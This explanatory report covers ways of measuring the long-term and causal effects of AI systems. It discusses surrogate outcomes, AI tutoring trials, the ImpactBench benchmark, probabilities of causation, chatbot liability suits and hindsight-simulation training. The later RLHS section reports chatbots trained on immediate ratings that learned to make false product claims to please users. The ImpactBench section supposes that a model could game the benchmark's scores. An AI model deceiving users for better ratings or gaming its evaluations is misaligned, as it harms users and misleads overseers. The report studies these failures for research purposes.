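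| Early data used | Early effect taken as the forecast | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| First 9 months | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| First 18 months | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| First 3 years | 10.8 | 6.5 |

From nine months on, the early effect was far too high to use as a forecast, because the programme helped most in the first years. With 18 months of data, the index came close to the true figure seven and a half years early. Its standard error was also 35% smaller than that of an estimate using the full nine years, because the index leaves out variation in later employment that is unrelated to early employment.

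This was a favourable test because all four sites ran versions of the same programme, and the first 18 months of employment were part of the nine-year average that the index was used to predict. Even so, a direct check showed that nine months of data or less did not capture all of the programme's effects on later employment.

Other tests have had mixed results. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), predictions made after the first month were indistinguishable from the effect on a company's actual revenue over 18 months. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (2023), Bernard, Lee and Wang applied the method to nine long randomised trials in development economics. The predictions were more precise than direct estimates but too low on average.

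### When a surrogate gets the sign wrong

Suppose the school wants to know in October how the maths tutor will affect pass rates on the December exam. In its records from the years before the tutor arrived, each extra point on homework practice was associated with a 0.8-percentage-point higher chance of passing. This autumn, pupils without the tutor average 50 points on their practice problems, and pupils with the tutor average 55. The index predicts pass rates of 60% and 64% respectively, so the school expects the tutor to lead to four more passes per hundred pupils. In December, 57% of the pupils with the tutor pass, compared with 60% of the others, so the true effect is three fewer passes per hundred.

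The school assigned pupils at random, so the first assumption held. The second failed. In earlier years, pupils mostly raised their practice scores by learning maths, but now they can also do so by copying the tutor's answers. Among pupils with the same practice score, those with the tutor are 7 points less likely to pass:

true effect = 0.8 × 5 − 7 = −3 points.

The third assumption also failed, because no pupil in the old records could get a practice score this way. The index depended on practice leading to learning, and with the tutor it no longer did.

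More records from earlier years would only have made the wrong answer more precise, since the index's confidence interval accounts for chance but not for a broken assumption. The school also could not have discovered the problem in October. Athey and colleagues prove that the three assumptions cannot be tested with the two data sets alone, so testing them requires observing the later outcome in the trial.

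Heart specialists learned this from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in the 1980s. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. The trial tested whether those drugs saved lives. Researchers first gave patients a drug to check that it suppressed their extra beats, then randomly assigned the patients it worked for to stay on the drug or take a placebo.

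According to the trial's 1991 report in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, died over an average of ten months (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs had reduced extra heartbeats, the surrogate measure, yet patients taking them died more than twice as often. Extra beats did predict death, but the drugs could also cause fatal heart rhythms, and counting extra beats did not reveal that danger.

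A surrogate can mislead even if the whole effect of a treatment passes through it. Suppose motivated pupils practise and revise more for the exam. Practice then looks more valuable in past data than it is, because revision produced some of the benefit. A tutor that increases practice but not revision will help less than the index predicts. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how a hidden common cause of this kind can produce a "surrogate paradox", in which short-term engagement rises while long-term retention falls. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the method for such cases.

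### Choosing and checking a surrogate

The school could have done better with a short quiz that pupils take without the tutor after two weeks. Copied answers raise practice scores but not quiz scores, so the quiz is closer to what the exam measures. Athey and colleagues recommend using several surrogates that would be hard to raise together without a real benefit. In their example, a clickbait ad attracts many clicks from people who aren't interested in the product. Adding time spent on the seller's website makes the prediction less misleading, because these visitors soon leave.

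The only way to check a surrogate is to run some trials until the later outcome can be measured. Sigerson and colleagues report broad agreement that even a few long experiments are worth running. But a surrogate that works for one kind of change may fail for another. On many platforms, users who return after 7 days are more likely to still be active after 60 days. If a team sends everyone a notification on the seventh day, more users will return that day, but they may be no more likely to stay.

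A company with many past experiments can learn directly which early effects predict late ones. But if chance puts a few unusually keen users into one group, that group will look better both early and late, even if the treatment does nothing. Across many experiments with small effects, these chance differences create a strong but false relationship between early and late effects. Analysts can avoid this by randomly splitting each experiment's users into halves, then measuring the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other.

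Athey and colleagues propose a shared library of surrogates that have correctly predicted long-term outcomes in several studies. For AI tutors, researchers could start such a library by giving the same two-week quiz in several trials and following the pupils until their final exams.

### Trials of AI and learning

A well-known trial of AI tutoring shows that practice scores can be badly misleading. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023, and gave some of them AI tutors. The paper appeared in *PNAS* in 2025, and an earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design in detail. About fifty classes had four 90-minute maths sessions each. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils solved practice problems, and then they took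 an exam on similar problems without any help.

The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to three conditions for the practice period. Some had only their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, a simple chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

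| Compared with notes and textbook only | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | +48% | −17% |
| GPT Tutor | +127% | −1% (not significant) |

An evaluator who saw only the practice scores would have recommended both tutors. Pupils' impressions were no more reliable. Those who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam.

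Exam scores probably fell more because students copied answers than because GPT Base gave bad advice. GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when asked for the answer, but scores did not fall clearly more on problems where its reasoning was more often wrong. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, which would make copying even more tempting. The result for GPT Tutor does not rule out harm, since its confidence interval runs from a fall of about 9% to a rise of about 7%.

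Each exam in this trial took place in the same session as the practice, so the trial measured what pupils had learned within 90 minutes. People often cite it as evidence of long-term harm, but it did not test whether pupils caught up before the end of term or whether the losses grew with further use.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* reports a larger trial with a delayed test. More than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Hamilton County Schools practised maths on the same software, with or without AI support, and took a test a week later on both practised and unpractised material. Pupils with AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but were more accurate on those they attempted. The school district could not rely on speed or accuracy as a surrogate for learning, because the AI would have looked harmful by the first measure and helpful by the second.

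How students use an AI system may matter more than whether they use it. In a field experiment at a university, encouraging students to use a course chatbot did not improve their midterm results. Later in the course, guidance on using it to learn raised final-exam scores by 0.21 standard deviations and the pass rate by 12 percentage points. This is good evidence for the guidance but not for the chatbot, because the students in the comparison group also had the chatbot.

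Combining studies does not yet settle whether the effects last. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant relationship between the length of a study's intervention and the size of its effect. A long intervention doesn't imply a long delay before the test, since a student can use a chatbot for a whole term and take the test on the last day. The finding might still suggest that benefits don't wear off as the novelty fades. The number of trials is growing quickly, but the date of the last test matters more for measuring late effects. Stanford SCALE's *Impact* repository listed 172 entries under randomised trials in December 2026, including a large trial in rural China and one of AI tutoring in a university course.

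### Studies of loneliness and professional skill

Well-being is harder to study than learning because people choose how much to talk to a chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They then measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

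The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on them, but the researchers had not randomised the amount of use, so heavy use may have made people lonelier or lonelier people may have used the chatbot more. The trial couldn't show whether having a chatbot is better or worse than having none, because everyone in it had one. Researchers could test the effect of use by randomly limiting it for some people and measuring loneliness in both groups several months later.

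The clearest warning that using AI may erode professional skill comes from a Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It followed 19 experienced doctors at four centres that had begun using AI to help spot growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before AI arrived, and in 22.4% of those they still did without it in the three months after. This is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

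This study measured how well professionals work when the AI is switched off, which is the right outcome to measure, but it was a before-and-after comparison with no control group. The patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed, which could explain some of the fall. If a hospital network introduced AI at different centres on different dates, the centres still without it could serve as a control group.

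### ImpactBench as a surrogate

Waiting months to see how each new model affects users is impractical, so developers would like to predict those effects from the model's behaviour. ImpactBench, an October 2026 benchmark, uses simulated conversations to score behaviours that experts believe affect people. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues state that the long-term consequences of these behaviours are unknown, so the scores are best treated as surrogate measures that nobody has yet checked against long-term outcomes.

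ImpactBench tests each behaviour in three scenarios, each with one version for a teenager and one for an adult. Models did worst on learning, where they showed the desired behaviour in 45.9% of tests for desired behaviours and avoided the undesired behaviour in only 16.3% of tests for undesired ones. They were also 26.7 percentage points less likely to offer small steps for the user to attempt when the simulated user was a teenager rather than an adult. This is a serious problem if behaving this way reduces learning as much as experts fear.

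These percentages are not estimates of how often models behave this way in ordinary use, because the simulated user is instructed to provoke a failure. The project's reviewers judged the pressure on the model to be significant or extreme in 71% of the conversations they sampled. The language model that judges the conversations may also introduce error. A majority of outside experts agreed with it in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, but the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, is also one of the ten models tested. It and GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from the same family, took the top two places. That ranking may be accurate, but repeating the scoring with a judge from another company would be a simple check.

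Even if the judge were perfectly accurate, its scores might not predict what happens to people. Researchers could check by randomly assigning students to the ten models for a term and then testing them without AI. If students of the higher-scoring models learned more, that would be evidence that the scores predict learning. But with only ten models, the correlation between scores and learning would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, even if the trial measured learning perfectly. Models also differ in many other ways, so a better-scoring model might teach better simply because it makes fewer mistakes.

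A stronger test would change one behaviour at a time. Researchers could instruct one version of a model to offer small steps and another to give complete solutions. They would confirm that the two versions score differently on ImpactBench, publish a prediction of how much more students will learn with the first, and test the students months later. After repeating this for several behaviours, they could compare the predicted effects with the actual ones. They could not do this for all 809 criteria, because estimating a separate weight for each would require at least 809 long experiments, but they could start with a few groups of criteria with a reliable outcome, such as learning.

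The trial in Turkey resembles one such experiment. GPT Tutor gave hints, the behaviour ImpactBench rewards, while GPT Base gave answers, and GPT Tutor's pupils did better on the exam. This supports the experts' view that giving hints is better. But GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions, so the hints may not account for all of the difference. Its pupils also did no better than those with only a textbook, so a tutor with a good ImpactBench score may avoid harm without helping pupils.

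Researchers would have to repeat the check after developers began training models to score well. A model might learn to ask "What do you think?" and then write the whole essay anyway. Its score would rise, as practice scores did with the school's maths tutor, but students might learn no more than before.

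## Tracing an outcome back to particular outputs

A trial can show that an AI maths tutor raises the failure rate by three percentage points. A parent whose child used the tutor and failed will want to know whether the tutor caused that failure, and perhaps which of its answers did. The parent can't learn either from the trial, because it measures the combined effect of a whole term of answers across a group of pupils.

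### The probability of necessity

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines the *probability of necessity* as the probability that an outcome would not have happened without the exposure, given that both happened. For the tutor, this is the probability that a pupil who had it and failed would have passed without it.

A randomised trial can't measure this probability, because nobody sees the same pupil's result both ways, but it does set limits. If r₁ is the risk of the bad outcome with the exposure and r₀ is the risk without it, then

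(r₁ − r₀)/r₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ the smaller of 1 and (1 − r₀)/r₁.

If the exposure lowers the risk, the lower limit is 0.

In the earlier example, 43% of pupils failed with the tutor and 40% without it, so the lower limit is 3/43, or 7%. The upper limit is 100%, because 60/43 is more than 1. The table of 100 pupils in that example shows both extremes. Of the 43 pupils who fail with the tutor in each column, 3 would have passed without it in the left-hand column, and all 43 would have passed without it in the right-hand column. A larger trial would not narrow this range, because the range comes from missing information rather than chance.

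If the tutor never helps anyone pass, the left-hand column is correct and the probability is exactly 7%. Epidemiologists call this assumption "no prevention". It is plausible for a poison but much less so for a tutor, which probably helps some pupils pass.

The upper limit falls below 100% only when the bad outcome is common. Suppose 90% of pupils fail a hard exam with the tutor and 70% fail without it. Only 30 pupils in 100 would have passed without the tutor, so it made the difference in at most 30 of the 90 failures, or 33%.

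The lower limit also equals 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the *relative risk*, r₁/r₀. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a relative risk above 2, which guarantees a probability of necessity above 50% if the groups are comparable. They call this requirement a conservative reading of the "more probable than not" standard. The tutor's relative risk is only 1.075, but that doesn't show that the tutor probably played no part in a given failure.

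### Narrowing the range

*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) shows that information about the people involved can narrow the limits. Suppose the trial had 100 weaker and 100 stronger pupils in each group. Of the weaker pupils, 70 fail with the tutor and 56 without it. Of the stronger pupils, 16 fail with it and 24 without it. The overall failure rates are still 43% with the tutor and 40% without it.

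The tutor now accounts for between 14 and 44 of the 70 failures among weaker pupils, and between 0 and 16 of the 16 among stronger pupils. The total is between 14 and 60 of the 86 failures, or 16% to 70%. The 7% figure is no longer possible, because the tutor evidently helps some stronger pupils pass. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows the limits in a similar way, using partial knowledge of which variables affect which.

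Records of what people choose for themselves can help even more. Tian and Pearl describe a hypothetical lawsuit over a drug. In a trial, 16 of 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 of 1,000 die without it, so the lower limit is 2/16, or 12.5%. Outside the trial, 2 of the 1,000 people who choose the drug die, and 28 of the 1,000 who avoid it die.

In an example by Tian and Pearl, a drug looks almost harmless in a trial and beneficial in ordinary use. Based on the trial, 28 of the 2,000 people in ordinary use would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The 28 deaths among those who avoided it account for all of these. Both users who died would therefore have lived without the drug, so the probability of necessity is 100%. The numbers are invented, and chance could easily explain a difference of two deaths in real data. But a chatbot developer with a large trial and millions of ordinary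 users could make the same calculation.

### Backup causes, small contributions and human decisions

The probability of necessity relies on the *but-for test*, under which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. This test can give strange results when a backup cause exists. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a dangerous dose is safe, and the user takes it and is poisoned. Without the chatbot, the user would have found the same wrong figure on a forum a minute later and been poisoned anyway, so by the but-for test the chatbot did not cause the poisoning. The forum did not cause it either, since the user never opened it.

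The computer scientist Joseph Halpern's definition of *actual causation* avoids this result by letting an analyst hold some facts fixed. The user did not read the forum. If that stays fixed and the chatbot's reply is removed, nobody is poisoned, so the reply was a cause. The but-for answer is still useful to a developer deciding whether to block such replies, because blocking this one would not have prevented the poisoning.

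Many small contributions create a different difficulty. Suppose a pupil will fail after copying 60 or more solutions in a term, and copies 100. The pupil would still fail if any one solution were removed. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern propose a *degree of responsibility* of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before this one became decisive. Here, 40 other solutions would have to be removed before removing one more prevented the failure, so each has a degree of 1/41.

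In their election example, each of the winner's voters has a degree of responsibility of 1 in a 6–5 vote and 1/6 in an 11–0 vote. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives 1/501 for a vote of 1001–0. The degrees can add up to more than 1, as they do in the 11–0 vote, where they total 11/6, so they are not shares of a whole.

*Blame* also depends on what people knew. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) describes ten marksmen who fire at a prisoner when only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman who fired the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, a developer may deserve some blame for every answer of a risky kind, even if only one of them leads to harm.

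Often a person's decision comes between the output and the harm. As with the railway and the oil companies, the output can still be a cause, but the decision makes the counterfactual harder to estimate and may change who is legally responsible. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports on a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn. A court could accept these arguments without deciding whether the shooting would have happened without ChatGPT.

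### Definitions of harm

Measuring harm also requires a baseline. The most widely accepted definition in philosophy is that an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a number by comparing each person's outcome with what would have happened under a *default action*, such as giving a placebo. They count only the losses:

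harm = average of max(0, outcome under the default − actual outcome).

Benefit counts only the gains, and benefit minus harm equals the average effect. In one example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% survive, so the average effect is 30 percentage points. But Treatment 1 has a benefit of 30 points and no harm, while Treatment 2 has a benefit of 40 points and a harm of 10, because half of the patients it kills would have lived untreated.

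The two columns of pupils likewise have the same average effect, −3 points, but the harm is 3 points in one and 43 in the other. Richens and colleagues propose giving harm extra weight, so that an AI system choosing between the treatments would choose Treatment 1. Applying that weight exactly would require knowing how individuals respond, which cannot be determined from outcome statistics alone.

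In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object to measuring harm against a default action. Suppose the default is to follow the guidelines, and a doctor who does so prescribes the standard drug, but the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the illness. The calculated harm is zero because the doctor took the default action. Beckers and colleagues instead compare the outcome with a set level of well-being, which they call the *default utility*. Under their definition, an event harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse than this level and worse than an alternative outcome. They also use Halpern's definition of causation, which handles backup causes.

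The table applies both approaches to chatbots.

| Case | But-for comparison | Default action | Default utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a dangerous dose that the user would soon have found elsewhere | No harm | Harm, if the analysis ignores how the reply prevented the later search | Harm |
| A free chatbot declines to write a letter that would have won the user a job | Harm | No harm, if declining is the default | No harm, if the user had no claim to a letter |
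| A chatbot recommends the standard drug, and the user has a rare allergic reaction | Harm | No harm, if recommending it is the default | Harm |

Richens and colleagues' method requires the evaluator to choose which causal paths to count. Beckers and colleagues object that without a rule for making that choice, an evaluator can tailor the result. Their own definition leaves the evaluator similar freedom, since they give no general rule for setting the default utility and regard reasonable disagreement about it as a feature.

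The result also depends on which alternatives are considered. In one example, a self-driving car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary car and steers into a safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. The manufacturer assumes that drivers need ten seconds to react, so it compares hitting the fence only with the worse collision. Bob thinks the car should have alerted him and that he would have escaped unhurt. Applying the definition doesn't settle who is right, but it shows that they disagree about which options the car had.

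### Last-click credit

Advertisers have a quicker way of tracing sales to particular ads, called *last-click attribution*, which gives all the credit to the last ad a customer clicked before buying. Suppose someone watches a video ad on Monday, clicks a search ad on Friday and buys shoes. The table shows how many sales the retailer would have lost by removing each ad, depending on what the customer would otherwise have done.

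| The customer | Lost without the video ad | Lost without the search ad | Credit to the search ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| would have bought anyway | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| needed both ads | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| needed only the video ad | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| needed either ad | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The credit is the same in every row because it depends only on the order of the clicks. Splitting the sale equally between the ads would not solve the problem, because credits have to add up to the number of sales, and the ads' effects can add up to more or less than that. *Attributed, But Not Incremental* (2026) therefore treats credit as a fast, detailed signal and uses experiments to correct it.

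Last-click credit can still be a passable guide to spending. Gordon and colleagues found that decisions based on it differed from those based on randomised trials in 12% to 20% of campaigns. Decisions based on their model, which was trained on experiments, differed in 8% to 12%.

An investigator who blames a chatbot user's breakdown on the last message before it may be mistaken. That message may have been harmless and fifty earlier ones may have caused the breakdown, or the user might have had one anyway.

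### Randomising how a system responds

A developer can measure the effect of a kind of output by randomising it inside a working product. Suppose the tutor company gives a random half of its pupils full solutions when they ask for them, and gives the other half hints. Of the pupils who ask at least once, 46% fail in the first group and 41% in the second. Giving solutions instead of hints raises the failure rate among these pupils by 5 percentage points. The probability of necessity, which here is the probability that a pupil who got solutions and failed would have passed with hints, is at least 5/46, or about 11%.

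To measure effects on exam results, the company should randomise pupils rather than replies. Otherwise every pupil would get a mixture of hints and solutions, and the company could not separate their effects on the exam. Randomising single replies works for immediate outcomes, such as whether a pupil solves the next problem. The company can also test a second policy, such as shorter answers, at the same time by assigning it with a separate coin flip.

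This design picks up effects that the company's own logs would miss. As *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* points out for advertising, comparing the total purchases of random groups captures every sale the ads cause, wherever the customer buys. An exam likewise measures what pupils learned or failed to learn, even if they did the extra practice on paper. But the company still can't tell which of a pupil's 100 solutions mattered.

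Ethics limits what a developer can randomise. A trial is easiest to defend when experts disagree about which of two replies is better and both meet the product's safety rules. A developer who believes that one reply makes suicide more likely cannot ethically give it to half its users to measure the effect. The potential harm is far more serious than in Bing's experiment with worse search results, which mostly wasted people's time. Accepting the terms of service is also weak consent to an experiment on mental health, especially for a child.

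If a developer releases a new safeguard in stages, in random order, the people still waiting for it serve as a control group. But once the developer can protect everyone, delaying the release to collect more data is hard to justify. Randomised evidence is therefore scarcest for the gravest harms, whose causes people most want to know.

### Coincidence among a billion users

If a product has enough users, many tragedies will follow its use even if it causes none of them. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, and 10 in 100,000 of them would die by suicide each year without it. That is 100,000 deaths a year. If people use the chatbot on two days a week, regardless of how they feel, about 29,000 of those deaths will occur on a day of use. The number could be higher, because people in distress may look for someone to talk to.

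Real products are already close to this size. In a filing included with the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), lawyers for people suing OpenAI cite the company's figure of more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in August 2025. At the same assumed rate, 70,000 of them would die by suicide in a year. Even a list of thousands of users who died is therefore not enough to show that a chatbot increased the number of deaths.

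This arithmetic also does not show that the product is harmless. If the billion-user chatbot raised the rate by 1%, it would cause 1,000 extra deaths a year, which would be hard to notice among 100,000. It could also cause 3,000 deaths and prevent 3,000 others, leaving the total unchanged.

The estimate also depends on the comparison group. Suppose all 1,000 extra deaths occur among a million users who discuss suicide with the chatbot at length, 1,000 of whom would have died anyway. Across all users, the relative risk is 1.01 and the lower limit on the probability of necessity is about 1%. Within this group, deaths double and the lower limit is 50%. An investigator should therefore use the group most similar to the person who died, and read the conversations for further evidence.

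### Causation in *Raine v. OpenAI*

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT advised their son on methods and offered to help draft a suicide note. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges a longer causal chain, in which ChatGPT also displaced his ties to family and friends in pursuit of deeper engagement.

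OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that Adam had shown significant risk factors for several years before using ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In its filing, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI also attributes the harm "in whole or in part" to his misuse of the product.

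Earlier risk factors make it more likely that he would have died even without ChatGPT, but they can't show that it made no difference, since someone already at risk may also be easier to harm. The referrals show what some replies contained, but not how he responded to them or what effect the other replies had. The misuse argument is mainly about responsibility, and ChatGPT could still be a cause even if he misused it. The chat history gives the court a detailed record of what ChatGPT wrote, but it can't show directly what he would have done without ChatGPT.

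Lawyers in related cases claim more broadly that chatbots can cause psychosis and worsen delusions, particularly when they imitate human empathy. This is *general causation*, the claim that a product can cause a kind of harm. A court that accepted it would still have to decide *specific causation*, whether the product harmed this person. In California, the test is whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, so a plaintiff does not have to show that it was the only cause.

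In February 2026, a judge ordered *Raine* coordinated with 11 other cases, over the objection of Adam's father. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* states that the court "has not resolved duty, defect or causation". The judge now in charge appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers only in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). An earlier suit against another chatbot company, Character Technologies, settled before the court reached the merits.

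Cases against social media companies have gone further. Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports that verdicts in New Mexico and California in March 2026 found prominent companies liable for harm to minors. Those verdicts concerned different products and evidence, so they don't establish that ChatGPT caused any death.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight US states' main charge against OpenAI in October 2026 was that it made unfounded safety claims about harmful products. The states also describe individual cases of harm, but a claim about misleading the public may depend less on tracing a particular death to particular replies.

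## Using simulated or real consequences to train a system

If a school finds that its AI maths tutor lowers the pass rate, it can switch the tutor off. The company that makes the tutor could also train it on exam results, so that it gives more of the kinds of replies that led to passes. Researchers disagree about whether training on consequences makes AI systems more honest or encourages manipulation of people.

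### Why ratings at the end of a conversation reward optimism

Developers commonly train chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People, or a language model in their place, compare the chatbot's responses, and training makes responses like the preferred ones more likely. Someone who rates a chatbot's shopping advice right after the conversation has not yet used the product, so the rating is partly a prediction. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people generally judge unfinished behaviour by imagining where it will lead.

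The chatbot's words influence that prediction. It can get a higher rating by giving better advice or by making the user more hopeful about the same advice. Exaggeration raises the rating even when there is no good advice to give, for instance because none of the products suits the customer. This is one way the "alignment myopia" that Denton and colleagues describe could lead to harm.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, express the problem with two quantities. Let s be the state of the world, such as whether a television has the resolution a customer needs, and let z be the user's state of mind after the conversation. EU(s, z) is the expected utility, or benefit, to a user who acts on z when the world is in state s. Then

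foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the user's beliefs after the conversation

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from a world model.

A *world model*, here a language model, predicts what will happen. The user's beliefs affect both the foresight value and the hindsight value, because a misled user makes a misled choice either way. But the chatbot can raise the foresight value just by changing what the user believes about s. It can't raise the hindsight value this way, because the world model is not given the conversation and the chatbot's persuasion therefore doesn't affect the outcomes it predicts.

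### How hindsight simulation works

The training method in *RLHS*, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, has five steps:

1. The chatbot talks with a simulated customer who has a fixed requirement, such as 8K resolution.
2. The simulated customer thinks over the conversation and picks one of three products, or none.
3. The world model supplies the outcome, for example that the chosen television does not have 8K resolution.
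4. A rater, who may be a person or a language model, considers the conversation and the outcome together and picks the better of two such experiences.
5. A training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to respond more as it did in the preferred one.

Ordinary feedback skips step 3. Simulating outcomes avoids waiting for real ones and spares real people the results of bad advice. Liang and colleagues also prove that the comparison in step 4 approaches the true one as the simulation extends further, provided the outcomes are correct. If each simulated step counts 10% less than the one before, simulating 22 more steps cuts the largest possible error by about 90%.

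In one example, a simulated customer needs a television with 8K resolution at the lowest price. Television A costs $1,860 and C costs $1,438, and both have 8K resolution. B costs $1,010, but its resolution is not specified. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings correctly said that A and C had 8K resolution, but then recommended B as the cheapest 8K option, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

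Liang and colleagues score a purchase by its utility to the customer. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. A suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so C scores 1,438/1,438 = 1 and A would score 1,438/1,860 = 0.77.

Suppose the false claim left the customer 95% sure that B had 8K resolution. If B did have 8K, it would be the cheapest suitable television and score 1, so the foresight value is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90. If B turns out not to have 8K, the hindsight value is −1. The table shows what would happen if the two conversations formed a training pair.

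| | False claim about B | Accurate advice |
|---|---|---|
| Customer buys | B for $1,010 | C for $1,438 |
| Customer expects | an 8K television | an 8K television |
| Simulated outcome | no 8K resolution | 8K resolution |
| Utility | −1 | 1 |
| Likely choice of a rater who sees only the conversations | preferred | |
| Likely choice of a rater who also sees the outcomes | | preferred |

Training without the outcomes would make such false claims more common, because the first conversation would seem to offer the same resolution for $428 less. Including the outcomes in training would make these claims rarer.

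### Results with simulated and real customers

Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. The chatbot could see a table of each option's price and eight features, while the customer had to ask about the features. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models. The larger Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, the rater and the world model. Each setting had 10,000 comparisons for training.

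As the chatbot trained on ordinary feedback, simulated customers became more satisfied but their utility fell. The table gives the final results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping setting. PPO is a training algorithm that keeps collecting new responses from the chatbot, and DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons.

| Training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
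| PPO, hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Because no purchase scores below −1, an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable. Customers would have done better on average by buying nothing. With Llama-3-8B, ordinary feedback also raised immediate satisfaction and lowered utility for restaurants and courses.

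In one study, 200 people each received a requirement and shopped with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, chosen at random. They rated the service, learned whether anything they had bought met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
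| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first rating would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot, although it served people much better. Its training, which covered only shopping, may also have made it more truthful on other subjects. It averaged 0.50 on a set of tests for made-up information, compared with 0.44 before training and 0.43 after training on ordinary feedback.

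### Limits of the hindsight experiments

Real participants made hypothetical purchases. They chose from a short menu of questions, read replies written in advance and risked no money. Simulated customers and raters supplied all the training data. In a separate check, the simulated rater agreed with the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios tested. This is encouraging, but ten scenarios are too few to rule out a true agreement rate of about 75%.

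The outcomes were also unusually easy to define, since a product table shows whether a television has 8K resolution. A world model has no comparable reference for whether a change of career will make someone happier in five years. For such questions, a simulated outcome is a surrogate for the real one and can mislead in the same ways as other surrogates.

Liang and colleagues argue that mistakes in the world model matter less than mistakes in a user's forecast, because the chatbot has no incentive to distort the world model's predictions. They found some support for this when they replaced the large world model with the small chatbot's own model. Utility with PPO fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from ordinary feedback. But a chatbot can also exploit a mistake it didn't cause. If the world model always overrates extended warranties, for example, training will reward the chatbot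 for persuading customers to buy them.

The amount of hindsight raters get also matters. In most experiments, they learned only about the chosen product. In one case, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, which A offered for $950 and B for $770. A chatbot trained with this partial hindsight said that only A was suitable, so the customer bought it and got a utility of 770/950 = 0.81. The rater saw a satisfied customer and had no way to learn about the cheaper dishwasher.

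### When feedback rewards manipulation

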